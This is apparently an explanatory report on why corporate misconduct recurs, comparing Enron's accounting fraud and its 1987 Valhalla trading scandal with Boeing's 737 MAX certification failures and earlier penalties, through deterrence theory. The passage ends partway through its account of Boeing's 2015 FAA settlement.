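# Why corporate fraud and unsafe engineering recur after exposure: Enron and the Boeing 737 MAX

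## The two scandals and the theory of deterrence

Enron was a Houston energy company that filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, after its executives had spent years hiding losses from investors. Two Boeing 737 MAX passenger jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing later admitted that two employees had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certifies aircraft, about the plane's flight-control software. Both companies had records of misconduct before these scandals.

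In both scandals, prosecutors and courts acted against people and companies, partly to deter future offences by making potential offenders expect punishment. Specific deterrence aims to stop those who were punished from offending again, while general deterrence aims to discourage everyone else. A failure of deterrence is one possible explanation for misconduct that recurs after exposure, and such a failure could itself have several causes.

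### Enron

Enron began in 1985 with the merger of two natural gas pipeline companies under Kenneth Lay, its founder and chairman. It grew through the 1990s, mostly by trading energy. By 2001 it had the seventh-highest revenue of any company in America, as Justice Ginsburg noted in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Skilling v. U.S.* (2010).

Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, wanted a higher share price, and his pay depended on it. In early 1999 the shares already traded at about 25 times earnings, and he told managers "there ain't no more 'E' in the earnings". Any further rise had to come from the promise of growth. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *Skilling v. United States*, Skilling talked up two newer businesses, retail energy and broadband, while both were losing heavily. For the first quarter of 2001 Enron reported a $40 million profit on retail energy when it should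 have reported a $350 million loss. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, ran partnerships that did business with Enron and helped keep losses out of its accounts. He admitted to making at least $45 million from them, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*, a history of the congressional investigations.

Skilling resigned on 14 August 2001, after six months as chief executive. That month Sherron Watkins, a vice president, warned Lay in a letter that Enron could implode "in a wave of accounting scandals". The shares, which had been at $90 a year earlier, were at $20 on 22 October, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced an investigation, and at 26 cents on 30 November. Enron's bankruptcy two days later was then the largest in US history. The Levin Center, citing a documentary film, reports that some 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2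 billion in pension savings. CNN gives an estimate of $74 billion for all losses. A jury convicted Lay and Skilling in May 2006. Lay died six weeks later, before sentencing, and the court vacated his convictions. Skilling served about 12 years in prison. Fastow, who pleaded guilty and testified, served five.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first MAX on 8 March 2017, as the latest version of a jet that dates from 1967. The MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a pilot's command. The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS forced the nose down. A third pilot, riding in the spare seat, told the crew to cut the power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving,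 and they landed safely. The captain logged the warnings but didn't record that the crew had cut the power.

On 29 October 2018 a new crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off with 157 people on board. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The report's main figures at Boeing are Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, Michael Teal, its chief engineer, and Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot. Prosecutors charged only Forkner, and a jury acquitted him.

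In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), a deal in which prosecutors suspend a charge and later drop it if the company keeps set terms. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, according to Alan Levin's *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge* (2021). In January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX. That May the department told the court that Boeing had breached the DPA. A year later it reached a second settlement, agreeing not to prosecute Boeing in return for $1.1 billion and further reforms. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. The victims' families asked the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to undo the outcome, but it ruled against them in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Civil claims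 have outlasted the criminal case. A Chicago jury awarded one family $29 million in August 2026, according to BSS's *US jury awards $29 mn damages to Boeing 737 MAX victim's family* (2026).

### Three kinds of recurrence

Recurrence can mean that the same person offends again, that the same company does, or that other companies do something similar. The two cases are useful for studying different kinds of recurrence.

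The Enron case cannot show whether punishment reforms a company, because the bankruptcy left no company to reform. It does show that a trading scandal in 1987 did not prevent a far larger fraud in the following decade. Enron's former executives are also a very small sample for studying reoffending. Twenty years after the bankruptcy, NBC Boston reported that Skilling had gone back to Houston to work on an energy start-up and that Fastow was lecturing on fraud.

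Boeing survived, so it is a better case than Enron for studying repetition by the same company. The term "recidivism" still needs care, because prosecutors did not charge either of Boeing's later failures as a second fraud on the FAA. Boeing breached the DPA by failing to build a proper programme for preventing and detecting fraud, and the door-plug blowout was a manufacturing failure. The case offers almost no evidence about deterring individuals, since the one employee who stood trial was acquitted.

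It is hardest to tell from a case history whether other companies learned anything. Leslie Caldwell, the first head of the Justice Department's Enron Task Force, told CNBC that the prosecutions changed the culture at many companies and turned compliance from a neglected back-office job into something huge. Fastow maintains that misleading deals like Enron's are still common and that business still celebrates them. Caldwell has reason to believe her work succeeded, and Fastow is paid to lecture, so their opinions are weak evidence of how much other companies changed.

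### Becker's model

The standard theory of deterrence goes back to an article that the Chicago economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of that article, assumes that offenders choose the way everyone else does: a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as

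p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the chance of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, and U the satisfaction a person gets from a given income. For someone indifferent to risk, satisfaction simply tracks money, and the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Punishment requires that somebody discover the offence and that a penalty then follow, so it helps to split p in two. The offence pays when

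gain > detection probability × chance of punishment once detected × loss

with the gain counted over and above what honest business would have earned.

An offence might bring a gain of 10 and carry a 1/3 chance of detection, a 0.3 chance of punishment once detected, and a loss of 60 if punished. The expected loss is 1/3 × 0.3 × 60 = 6, so the offender gains 4 on average. Doubling the chance of detection, the chance of punishment, or the loss raises the expected loss to 12, which is 2 more than the gain.

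If the likelihood and severity of punishment are interchangeable, a government should raise whichever is cheaper. Detection takes investigators, whereas a bigger fine costs almost nothing to impose. Becker concluded that when offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best to let the chance of conviction fall close to zero and raise the punishment to match. On that view, the rare, ruinous punishment of a famous company is sound policy, at least as long as the fine does not exceed everything the company owns.

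### Certainty and severity

Most criminologists think the factors are not interchangeable. Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from decades of studies that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of punishment. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) adds that there is no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction or imprisonment increases deterrence. Detection is therefore the most important factor in the inequality.

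In Florida, penalties jump when an offender turns 18 and moves to the adult courts, so if harsher penalties deter crime, offending should drop at that birthday. David Lee and Justin McCrary found a drop too small to distinguish from zero. Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, also had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law did reduce crime, with arrest rates about 20% lower among people facing 25 years or more for a third serious conviction. But Nagin notes that the cost of such sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

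Becker knew that judges considered the certainty of punishment a better deterrent than its severity, and his model explained this by attitudes to risk. In the example, doubling the chance of detection leaves the offender with a 20% chance of losing 60, while doubling the loss leaves a 10% chance of losing 120. A cautious person fears the second more, while a gambler fears it less. Becker reasoned that if certainty deters better, offenders must be gamblers.

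Nagin has an explanation that seems likelier for executives. Much of what offenders lose by getting caught is informal (family, friends, work, standing), and they lose it on arrest, whatever the sentence. Suppose the loss from discovery alone is 9. The expected loss is then 1/3 × (9 + 0.3 × 60) = 9. Doubling the formal penalty raises it to 15, and doubling detection raises it to 18, because detection brings both kinds of loss. Other reasons are that each extra year on a long sentence deters less than the year before, and that offenders often know little about the penalties they face.

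The inequality also leaves out the speed of punishment. A literature review by the research company NSI (2024) ranked likelihood first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, which researchers have seldom managed to measure. The legal response was slow in both scandals. The Enron verdicts came four and a half years after the bankruptcy, and the Boeing charge came more than two years after the first crash.

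Most of this research concerns street crime, and it is unclear how well it applies to corporate crime, where the evidence is thinner. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, found 265 eligible studies and could not detect a consistent effect of punitive sanctions on individuals or companies. The average effects were mostly in the direction of deterrence, but they were small and none was statistically significant. Combinations of several kinds of sanction did slightly better. Studies with weaker designs also tended to find stronger effects, which gives some reason to doubt the effects reported.

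### The company and the manager

The people who run a company, rather than the company itself, weigh the odds, and they have their own gains and losses. The inequality must therefore be applied separately to the company and to those people.

In the example, the company gains 10 and expects to lose 6. Suppose the manager who makes the decision earns a bonus of 2. If the offence comes out, the manager has only a 0.05 chance of being punished, with a personal loss of 60. The manager's expected loss is 1/3 × 0.05 × 60 = 1, so the manager also expects to gain from the offence. If the company's loss triples to 180, its expected loss rises to 18, and the shareholders would be much better off without the offence. The manager's expected gain stays the same unless the company passes the loss on through pay or dismissal.

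Enron shows how far the two sums can diverge. In 2000 it paid its executives $750 million in cash bonuses, while its net income was $975 million. A year later the shareholders had almost nothing. In September 2001, a month after resigning, Skilling sold 500,000 shares and netted more than $15 million. His lawyers argued on appeal that the conduct was for Enron's benefit and not at its expense, but the distinction is thin when pay rises with the share price. Simpson and colleagues define corporate crime by its benefit to the company, but concede that the line is blurred because a manager who offends for the firm may be rewarded with a bonus or promotion.

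At Boeing the money came from the company. Shareholders sued current and former directors and officers over the problems that led to the door-plug blowout, but a Delaware court dismissed the suit, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*. Managers can also be rewarded for delivering an aircraft well before its faults show, and a penalty years later has to outweigh those rewards to deter them. Teal had moved to Boeing's 777X programme by November 2017 and Leverkuhn to another vice presidency by July 2018, both before the first crash. There is no reason to think these were anything other than ordinary career moves.

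### Acts that nobody calculated

This account assumes that someone weighed the odds, but the main rival explanation is that in many such cases nobody did. The House staff, who were critical of Boeing, described "technical miscalculations and troubling management misjudgments" and faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. An engineer who sincerely expects pilots to cope does not consider a crash or the fine that might follow. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the design itself was not an offence, and there was no penalty to deter it. The criminal charge covered only what two employees told the FAA. People can also drift into bad practice gradually, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance.

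Becker anticipated this objection. His model requires only that offences become rarer as the risk of detection and punishment rises, not that offenders have "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation". That pattern could hold for managers in general even if few of them calculate the risk. The disagreement is therefore about whether behaviour responds to that risk at all. Someone who knows an act is wrong and does it anyway might respond, but someone who does not see it as an offence has no reason to consider the risk.

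Enron offers evidence for both sides. Skilling's share sale looks calculated. When he learned that the broker would have to report it, he held the order, obtained a letter confirming that he was no longer an Enron manager, and then sold, with instructions that people at Enron should not hear of it. The head of the retail business seems to have gone along with the others at the meeting that approved hiding the unit's losses, more than to have weighed the risk of prison. Recalling that meeting at the trial, this executive wished to have "stepped up from that table and walked away".

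Fastow says that "you can follow all the rules, and yet still be committing fraud". Watkins, who once reported to Fastow, does not accept the implication that he was innocent and says he deliberately looked for ambiguity in the rules to get the result he wanted.

### What two cases cannot prove

This report compares Enron and the 737 MAX because they went wrong, which limits what the comparison can prove. Simpson and colleagues complain that most research on corporate offending consists of after-the-fact studies of "often sensational events", and both cases fit that description. Enron paid its executives in shares and Boeing pressed its staff to meet schedules, but many companies did the same and never defrauded an investor or lost an aircraft. Unless the comparison includes those companies, we cannot tell whether share pay or schedule pressure raises the risk.

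Deterrence is even harder to judge from individual cases, because an executive who thought of Skilling's sentence and reported a loss honestly appears in no case file. Undiscovered frauds are missing too, and researchers can only estimate their number. A single case can still disprove an unqualified claim, such as that a company under a DPA will keep its terms. The Justice Department judged that Boeing had broken the terms of its agreement. A case can also show whether the people involved considered detection or punishment at all.

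## How Enron's fraud worked, and the 1987 trading scandal before it

### Valhalla

Enron had its first scandal in 1987, two years after the merger that created it, at Enron Oil, a trading unit in Valhalla, New York, that bet on the price of crude. The unit's president, Louis Borget, reported profits of $10 million in 1985 and $28 million in 1986. Enron needed the money because it owed about $4 billion, its other businesses were losing money, and its bank loans required it to earn at least 1.2 times its interest every quarter, according to McLean and Elkind's *Please Keep Making Us Millions* (2003), a chapter of their history of the company.

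On 23 January 1987 a New York bank called David Woytek, Enron's head of internal audit, about an account in Enron's name. About $5 million had come in from the Channel Islands, and more than $2 million had gone out to the personal account of Thomas Mastroeni, the unit's treasurer. Woytek's deputy could not find the account in Enron's books.

Borget's superiors in Houston explained that management had asked the unit to move profits from 1986 into 1987, and that Borget had done so with pairs of prearranged trades. Enron Oil might lose $1 million on a contract in December, then get it back from the same trading partner on a second contract in January. Neither side gained or lost money overall, but $1 million of Enron Oil's profit moved into the new year. Woytek described this in a memo to Kenneth Lay and other executives as the creation of "fictitious losses".

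Borget and Mastroeni came to Houston on 2 February to defend themselves. Witnesses disagree about whether Lay was in the room. Mastroeni brought altered bank statements, and the auditors knew they were altered because they had the originals from the bank. Mastroeni said he had been hiding a bonus to a trader that he didn't want to explain to head office. Most of the executives seemed to accept this, and neither man was reprimanded. Head office then called the internal auditors back from Valhalla before they had finished and passed the inquiry to Arthur Andersen, Enron's outside auditor. Mick Seidl, Lay's deputy, sent Borget a memo of Andersen's concerns so that he could prepare for the interview. In a later telex, Seidl praised Borget's integrity and wrote, "Please keep making us millions".

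Andersen reported to the board's audit committee in late April. Its accountants could not establish who owned the unit's supposed trading partners, and they had found that Borget and Mastroeni destroyed the daily reports that would have shown whether they kept to their trading limits. But Andersen declined to say whether the trades were legal or large enough to matter to Enron's accounts, and relied on a letter from Enron's lawyers saying no disclosure was necessary. Woytek recalls Lay telling the directors that the traders made too much money to let go. The committee agreed "with reservations" to a plan that kept both men and gave the unit a new finance chief, who reported to Borget. In August the board raised Borget's trading limits by 50%.

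By then Borget was betting that oil prices would fall, but they kept rising. He doubled his bets to win the money back until he confessed to Seidl on 9 October. The unit had sold 84 million barrels it did not own, though its limit at the start of the year had been 8 million. Mike Muckleroy, an Enron executive and former commodities trader, had repeatedly warned Seidl about the unit and had then gone to Lay. He spent three weeks buying back the position while bluffing other traders about its size. The final loss was about $142 million, or $85 million after tax.

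Accounts differ on how close this came to sinking Enron. McLean and Elkind write that covering the position at once would have cost well over $1 billion and forced the company into bankruptcy. Robert Bradley, who interviewed Borget, Seidl and Muckleroy, replies in Political Capitalism's *Crisis at Enron Oil Corporation* that the paper loss peaked at about $300 million, while Enron's net worth was about $1.2 billion. The higher figure is the full price of buying 84 million barrels, but Enron would have resold that oil at prices already agreed, so it stood to lose only the difference. Each further $1 rise in the price of a barrel would have added $84 million to the loss. Muckleroy thought a $3 rise, adding about $250 million, would have finished the company. Enron would still have been solvent on paper, but it also had more than $1 billion of short-term loans to renew, and its lenders might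 have refused before it could show them that it was solvent.

Lay told reporters that "two senior people" had colluded, and called the loss an "expensive embarrassment", as Frank (1987) reported in *Enron to Close Unit After Costly Trades*. Enron dismissed both men and closed the unit. They and several brokers had also stolen $3.8 million from the company. Borget pleaded guilty to three felonies and received a year in jail, while Mastroeni pleaded guilty to two and received a suspended sentence. Enron restated three and a half years of accounts and blamed unauthorized activities. Prosecutors did not charge Enron and said there was no indication that it had known Borget's tax information was false, although Woytek had written to Lay about fictitious losses early in 1987.

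The internal auditors had been right in January 1987, but it made no difference. Andersen was still Enron's auditor and Lay was still its chairman in 2001.

### Booking future profits at once

The later fraud also shifted profits between years, but on a far larger scale and partly through methods that are legal when used honestly. One was mark-to-market accounting, which records a contract at its estimated present value. This works well for shares or oil futures because their prices are public. Enron also used it for long-term energy contracts that had no market price, so their recorded value depended on Enron's own forecasts.

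Suppose Enron signs a five-year contract to supply electricity and expects to make $10 million at the end of each year. Under conventional accounting, it would record $10 million a year. Discounted at 8%, the five payments are worth $39.9 million today, and under mark-to-market accounting Enron records all of that as profit on signing, before any cash has come in. It records the other $10.1 million over the following five years.

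A manager who raises the forecast from $10 million a year to $12 million increases the profit reported on signing from $39.9 million to $47.9 million. Suppose Enron uses the original forecast, but the contract earns only $5 million a year. Enron will collect $25 million in total after reporting a profit of $39.9 million, so it must record a net loss of about $15 million over the following years unless it avoids admitting that the forecast was wrong.

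The method also makes growth hard to sustain. In the year after signing, the contract adds only about $3.2 million to profit, even if everything goes to plan. Enron has to sign another contract almost as big to match the $39.9 million, and a bigger one to show growth.

The *Report of Investigation* by Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), usually called the Powers Report, includes an example. Enron's board commissioned the report as the company was collapsing. One of Enron's investment partnerships owed it an annual management fee. In March 1998 Enron relabelled 80% of the fee as a "required payment", without changing the amount. It then valued the payments due up to June 2003 at $28 million and immediately recorded $25.7 million of income, instead of about $5 million a year over the period. Witnesses said that Ben Glisan, who handled the accounting, had suggested the change so that Enron could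 report higher earnings that quarter. Powers and his colleagues did not call this mark-to-market accounting, but it had the same effect. They doubted that it was proper because Enron had yet to do most of the managing.

Enron's directors knew that its valuations could be disputed. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), they heard in May 2000 that two divisions disagreed about how to value energy contracts, and they did not object when the company chose the more aggressive model. Four months after the bankruptcy, Enron announced that its books might overstate its assets by up to $24 billion.

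### Special purpose entities

Enron recorded profits before the cash arrived, so it still needed money to pay for power plants and other investments. New investments typically took one to three years to produce much cash, and the company already had a lot of debt. More borrowing would have endangered the credit rating on which its trading business depended, while issuing new shares would have spread its earnings over more shares. Enron therefore had other companies borrow the money.

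A special purpose entity is a separate company set up for a particular transaction. Under the accounting rules of the time, Enron could leave such an entity's debts off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested at least 3% of its capital, and kept that money at risk throughout. An entity could therefore borrow $97 million of its $100 million in capital, often with a guarantee from Enron, as long as an outsider invested the other $3 million and stood to lose it.

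Enron failed even this test with Chewco, an entity that Andrew Fastow's finance group created in November 1997. Enron and California's public pension fund jointly owned an investment partnership, and Enron wanted to buy out the fund's share for $383 million. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to put the partnership's debts on its own balance sheet. Chewco, run by Fastow's subordinate Michael Kopper, became that partner.

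Chewco's money came from a $240 million bank loan that Enron guaranteed, a $132 million advance from the partnership itself and $11.5 million of supposed outside equity, almost exactly 3% of the total. Enron had not found an outside investor. Kopper put in $125,000, and Barclays supplied the remaining $11.4 million through "equity loans", which were documented so that the bank could treat the money as a loan and Enron could treat it as equity. Powers and his colleagues note that such arrangements were not unusual at the time. But Barclays also insisted on $6.6 million in cash as security, which left Chewco with at most $4.9 million of equity at risk, or about 1.3%.

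In November 2001 Enron admitted that Chewco and an entity used in a later deal had failed the test. Putting them back into the accounts erased $508 million of profit for 1997 to 2000, about a fifth of what Enron had reported, and added at least $561 million of debt in each of those years.

It is not clear that anyone planned this. Powers and colleagues point out that Enron had every reason to structure Chewco correctly, and another $6.6 million of real outside money would have gone most of the way to solving the problem. They could not tell whether the cause was carelessness or employees putting their own interests first, and Kopper, Glisan and Andersen would not discuss it with them. Kopper and a friend still received more than $10 million on their $125,000 investment.

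### Fastow's partnerships

Fastow had wanted to run Chewco himself, but lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role. In 1999 he proposed two partnerships that he would run openly, LJM1 and LJM2, named after the initials of his wife and children. LJM1 raised $15 million from entities linked to two banks, and LJM2 received commitments of $394 million from about 50 investors. Fastow argued that the partnerships could buy assets from Enron faster and more cheaply than strangers could. But as Enron's chief financial officer, he had a duty to get the best price for assets that he wanted LJM to buy for as little as possible.

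Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, Enron sold its interests in seven assets to the LJM partnerships. This took the assets off its balance sheet and in some cases let it record a gain. Enron later bought five of them back, some within months. The partnerships made a profit every time, even on assets that seemed to have lost value. In at least three cases there was some evidence that Enron had promised in advance to protect LJM from loss, which would make the "sale" more like a loan with the asset as security. Powers and his colleagues thought some of the repurchases might have more innocent explanations. Fastow told a board committee that LJM deals had produced $229 million of earnings in the second half of 1999, when Enron's pre-tax earnings were $570 million.

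LJM's other business was "hedging" Enron's investments. Enron had paid $10 million for shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company, and their value had risen to about $300 million. Enron had already counted the increase as profit and did not want to report a loss if the price fell. LJM1 set up an entity that agreed to cover such a loss, mainly with Enron shares that Enron had supplied. When Enron ended the arrangement in 2000, the terms were so generous that Fastow's family foundation turned $25,000 into $4.5 million in about two months. Two other employees each made $1 million from $5,800.

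Powers and his colleagues put Fastow's total gain at $30 million or more. In *Enron on trial*, Elkind (2006) gives a later figure of $60.6 million.

### The Raptors

In 2000 Enron extended the Rhythms idea to many investments, using four special purpose entities called Raptors. LJM2 supplied the outside equity, and Enron supplied most of the rest in its own shares or rights to receive them.

Suppose Enron holds shares in a start-up worth $100 million. A Raptor agrees to cover any fall in their value, and its main asset is $100 million of Enron stock. The shares fall to $60 million. Enron has lost $40 million, but the Raptor now owes it $40 million, so Enron records a gain that cancels the loss. In a real hedge, an outsider would bear the loss, but the Raptor can pay only with what Enron gave it, so Enron's shareholders still bear the loss even though it no longer appears in Enron's earnings.

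The arrangement also fails when Enron most needs it. If Enron's own shares have meanwhile fallen by 70%, the Raptor has only $30 million to cover a $40 million payment, and Enron has to report the shortfall as a loss.

In the second half of 2000, the Raptors contributed $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax earnings. By March 2001, two of the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed, and Enron faced a charge of more than $500 million. It avoided the charge by giving the Raptors rights to another $800 million of its own shares, apparently without telling the board. Some employees said Skilling approved this, which he denied.

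The investments and Enron's shares kept falling, and in September Enron closed the Raptors. On 16 October it announced a $544 million after-tax charge and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Within seven weeks it was bankrupt. Powers and his colleagues concluded that the Raptors and similar deals had inflated earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

Enron's fraud extended beyond the partnerships. The Powers committee could not compel testimony, and the board had not asked it to examine the retail or broadband businesses. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, later admitted helping to hide hundreds of millions of dollars of retail losses inside the profitable trading unit, a method that required no special purpose entity.

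### Who could have stopped it

Enron's code of conduct barred employees from owning a stake in any business that dealt with the company, unless Enron's chief executive decided the stake would do no harm. Lay made that decision for Fastow and asked the board to ratify it. The directors did so for three partnerships in 1999 and 2000, although the third never became active. They approved the first at a special meeting by telephone, with little debate.

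The board's conditions were that Causey and the chief risk officer review every LJM deal and that the compensation committee review what Fastow earned. The two officers interpreted their duties narrowly, and nobody asked Fastow how much he had made until October 2001, after newspapers had begun writing about it. Jeffrey McMahon, then Enron's treasurer, says he told Skilling in March 2000 that Fastow was pressing Enron's negotiators to go easy on LJM. Skilling disputes parts of this account.

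All 13 directors whom Senate staff interviewed denied that they had failed in their duties. They said managers and auditors had hidden the problems from them, which is partly true. There is no sign that the board knew of Kopper's stake in Chewco, and it probably did not know about the rescue of the Raptors. But it knew that the chief financial officer was trading with Enron, because it had given him permission. In February 1999 Andersen told the audit committee that some of Enron's accounting practices "push limits", according to the lawyer for one of the Andersen partners present. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman, did not remember that phrase, and no director asked for a second opinion.

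An Enron director's pay was worth about $350,000 in 2000, more than twice the average at large American companies. Much of it came in shares and options, so directors gained from a high share price but stood to lose a lot if it collapsed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that some directors also had other financial ties to the company. It is harder to show that these interests changed any director's vote.

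When one Andersen partner heard about LJM in May 1999, he called it "terrible from a business point of view" and wondered why any sane director would approve it. David Duncan, who led the Enron account, agreed, but he was willing to support the plan if the board approved it. The directors said they had relied on Andersen, so each side had treated the other's consent as a safeguard.

In February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and described Enron's mark-to-market earnings as "intelligent gambling", but decided to keep the client. A week later, Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen would approve the accounts without reservation. The firm earned $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM deals, on top of its regular audit fees. CNN (2002) reported that Andersen, which prosecutors later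 indicted, called the Powers Report an attempt to protect Enron's leaders by shifting blame to others. The criticism has some force, since Herbert Winokur, one of the three members of the committee that wrote the report, had chaired the board's finance committee. But he took no part in the report's harsh judgments of the board.

The lawyers at Vinson & Elkins, Enron's longstanding outside counsel, sometimes gave unwelcome advice. They were among those who told Fastow that his role in Chewco would need disclosure, so he put Kopper in charge instead. In 2001 they agreed with Enron's own lawyers that the company did not owe Chewco a $2.6 million tax payment, but Enron paid it anyway. Still, they kept preparing the documents, and they helped write public statements that disclosed the LJM partnerships but obscured how much Fastow stood to make. Objecting more forcefully would have risked losing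 a major client.

The partnerships were a source of business for the banks. Barclays lent to Chewco, with a guarantee from Enron on the main loan and cash security on part of the rest. Affiliates of Merrill Lynch, J.P. Morgan and Citicorp were among the apparent investors in LJM2. According to LJM2's sales document, Fastow's access to Enron's information would "contribute to superior returns". Investors who read that had good reason to suspect that their own returns would come at Enron's expense.

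### Pay

Enron often paid people according to reported profit, so anyone who could influence the accounts could also influence pay. The Valhalla traders shared a bonus pool of $9.4 million in 1986, equal to a third of the profit they reported. Borget testified that one of his superiors approved bonuses as though the profits Borget had shifted were still in the year the unit earned them. Moving profits for Houston therefore did not reduce the traders' bonuses.

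Mark-to-market accounting increased the temptation. In the electricity example, a manager with a 5% bonus on reported profit would collect about $2 million on signing, and might have moved to another job by the time the forecast proved wrong. Share awards created a similar temptation. Kenneth Rice, who ran the broadband business, sold more than $53 million of Enron shares while the company was promoting broadband to investors. He later pleaded guilty to misleading them. Senate investigators faulted the directors for failing to monitor how much cash the 2000 bonus plans would drain, and for letting Lay abuse a multimillion-dollar personal credit line that Enron financed.

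The LJM partnerships added a more direct conflict of interest. They paid the bonuses, and in some cases the salaries, of Enron employees who worked for them. Some employees who profited from the Rhythms deal had represented Enron in its dealings with LJM that same year.

### Did Valhalla teach tolerance?

McLean and Elkind call Valhalla "the canary in the coal mine". In their view, Enron's leaders showed in 1987 that they would overlook dishonesty as long as it was profitable, and this led to the later fraud. Another interpretation is that Valhalla was a failure of trading controls that could happen at any company with a dishonest trader, and had little to do with Fastow's partnerships.

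The second view fits the autumn of 1987 better than the spring. Borget hid his losing bets from Houston, and better controls might have exposed them. But in February the controls had worked. A bank had raised the alarm, the auditors had found the altered statements, and senior executives had seen the evidence. In the deterrence model's terms, the misconduct had been detected, but the chance of punishment was close to zero as long as the unit made money. Enron dismissed the traders only after they lost money. Prosecutors charged none of the executives who had protected them.

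Many of the same people were still in place when Fastow proposed LJM. Lay was chairman, Jaedicke led the audit committee and Andersen audited the accounts. Three other directors had been on the board since 1985. They could have learned from Valhalla that a profitable arrangement can continue despite an auditor's doubts, but their presence does not prove that they did.

The people who designed the later fraud were not at Enron during the 1987 scandal. Lay hired Skilling in 1990, and Fastow was one of Skilling's first recruits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader's Effect Felt Powerfully in the West*. Enron's tolerance of the misconduct at Valhalla also did not lead quickly to another scandal. Rich Kinder, a tough manager whom former colleagues credit with bringing discipline to the company, became chief operating officer in 1990. Skilling took over that job in 1997, the first year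 whose accounts Enron had to restate in 2001. The gap between the scandals may partly reflect where investigators looked, since the Powers committee examined only deals with employees' partnerships. Still, it counts against the idea that Valhalla corrupted the whole company.

A common cause explains the two scandals more plausibly than a lesson passed from one group to the next. In both periods, Enron depended on reported earnings to keep its lenders happy, and its leader, by all accounts, disliked bad news and found it hard to say no (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Those conditions could have produced the second scandal without the first, and the Valhalla scandal did not change them.

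On 23 October 2001, Lay told employees that the 1987 Valhalla trading scandal "could have taken the company down". Bradley notes that Lay had not said this in 1987. The same day, Lay assured investors that he and the board had "the highest faith and confidence" in Fastow, but Enron removed Fastow the next day.

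## How the 737 MAX was certified, and Boeing's earlier penalties

### Corruption in government contracts

Prosecutors never charged Enron over Valhalla, so the company had not been punished before its later fraud. Boeing had paid several penalties before the MAX crashes, the largest over two scandals in its government business.

Darleen Druyun was the Air Force's most senior career procurement officer until 2002. Boeing recruited her while she was still overseeing contracts that it hoped to win. It later fired her and its chief financial officer, Michael Sears. Both pleaded guilty to breaking conflict-of-interest laws and went to prison, Druyun for nine months. Phil Condit, the chief executive, resigned in December 2003, soon after the dismissals. In the other scandal, Boeing used documents belonging to its rival Lockheed to compete for government rocket launches. A grand jury indicted two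 Boeing employees, and the government took about $1 billion worth of launches away from the company, according to CBS News' *Boeing Tentatively Settles For $615M*.

Boeing settled both matters in June 2006 for $615 million, which the Department of Justice called its largest settlement with a defence contractor. Of that, $565 million settled civil claims and $50 million was a criminal penalty under a DPA. The deal required no new admission of wrongdoing, as Government Executive's *Boeing may pay $615 million to close federal contracting investigations* (2006) reported while the two sides were finishing it. For two years, Boeing risked prosecution or an additional $10 million penalty if its senior executives committed federal crimes and it failed to report them. Those terms expired ten years before the first MAX crash, and Boeing's 2021 agreement was its second DPA.

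In 2014 Boeing paid another $23 million to resolve allegations that it had billed the Air Force for false labour charges on cargo aircraft, according to the Department of Justice's *Boeing Pays $23 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2014). This one settlement is weak evidence that the 2006 penalty failed, because Boeing does so much government work and the settlement involved a different kind of conduct.

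### The 2015 safety settlement

Boeing's settlement with the FAA was a response to problems that had already recurred. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open investigations into Boeing's commercial aircraft business. The problems under investigation included millions of misshapen fasteners, tools left inside aircraft and subcontractors who falsified certification records. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in most of the cases Boeing already knew of a problem and had failed to fix it, prevent it from recurring, or tell the FAA promptly.

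Boeing paid $12 million and promised to improve its manufacturing and compliance over five years. If it missed its targets, the FAA could demand up to $24 million more. The FAA called these "stiff penalties". In 2018 Boeing's gross profit was nearly $20 billion, or about $12 million every five hours.

One term concerned delegated certification, in which the FAA lets a manufacturer's employees make safety findings on its behalf. The FAA had found that some of these employees were representing Boeing's interests instead. The term barred the two most senior people in Boeing's programme from advocating for the company.

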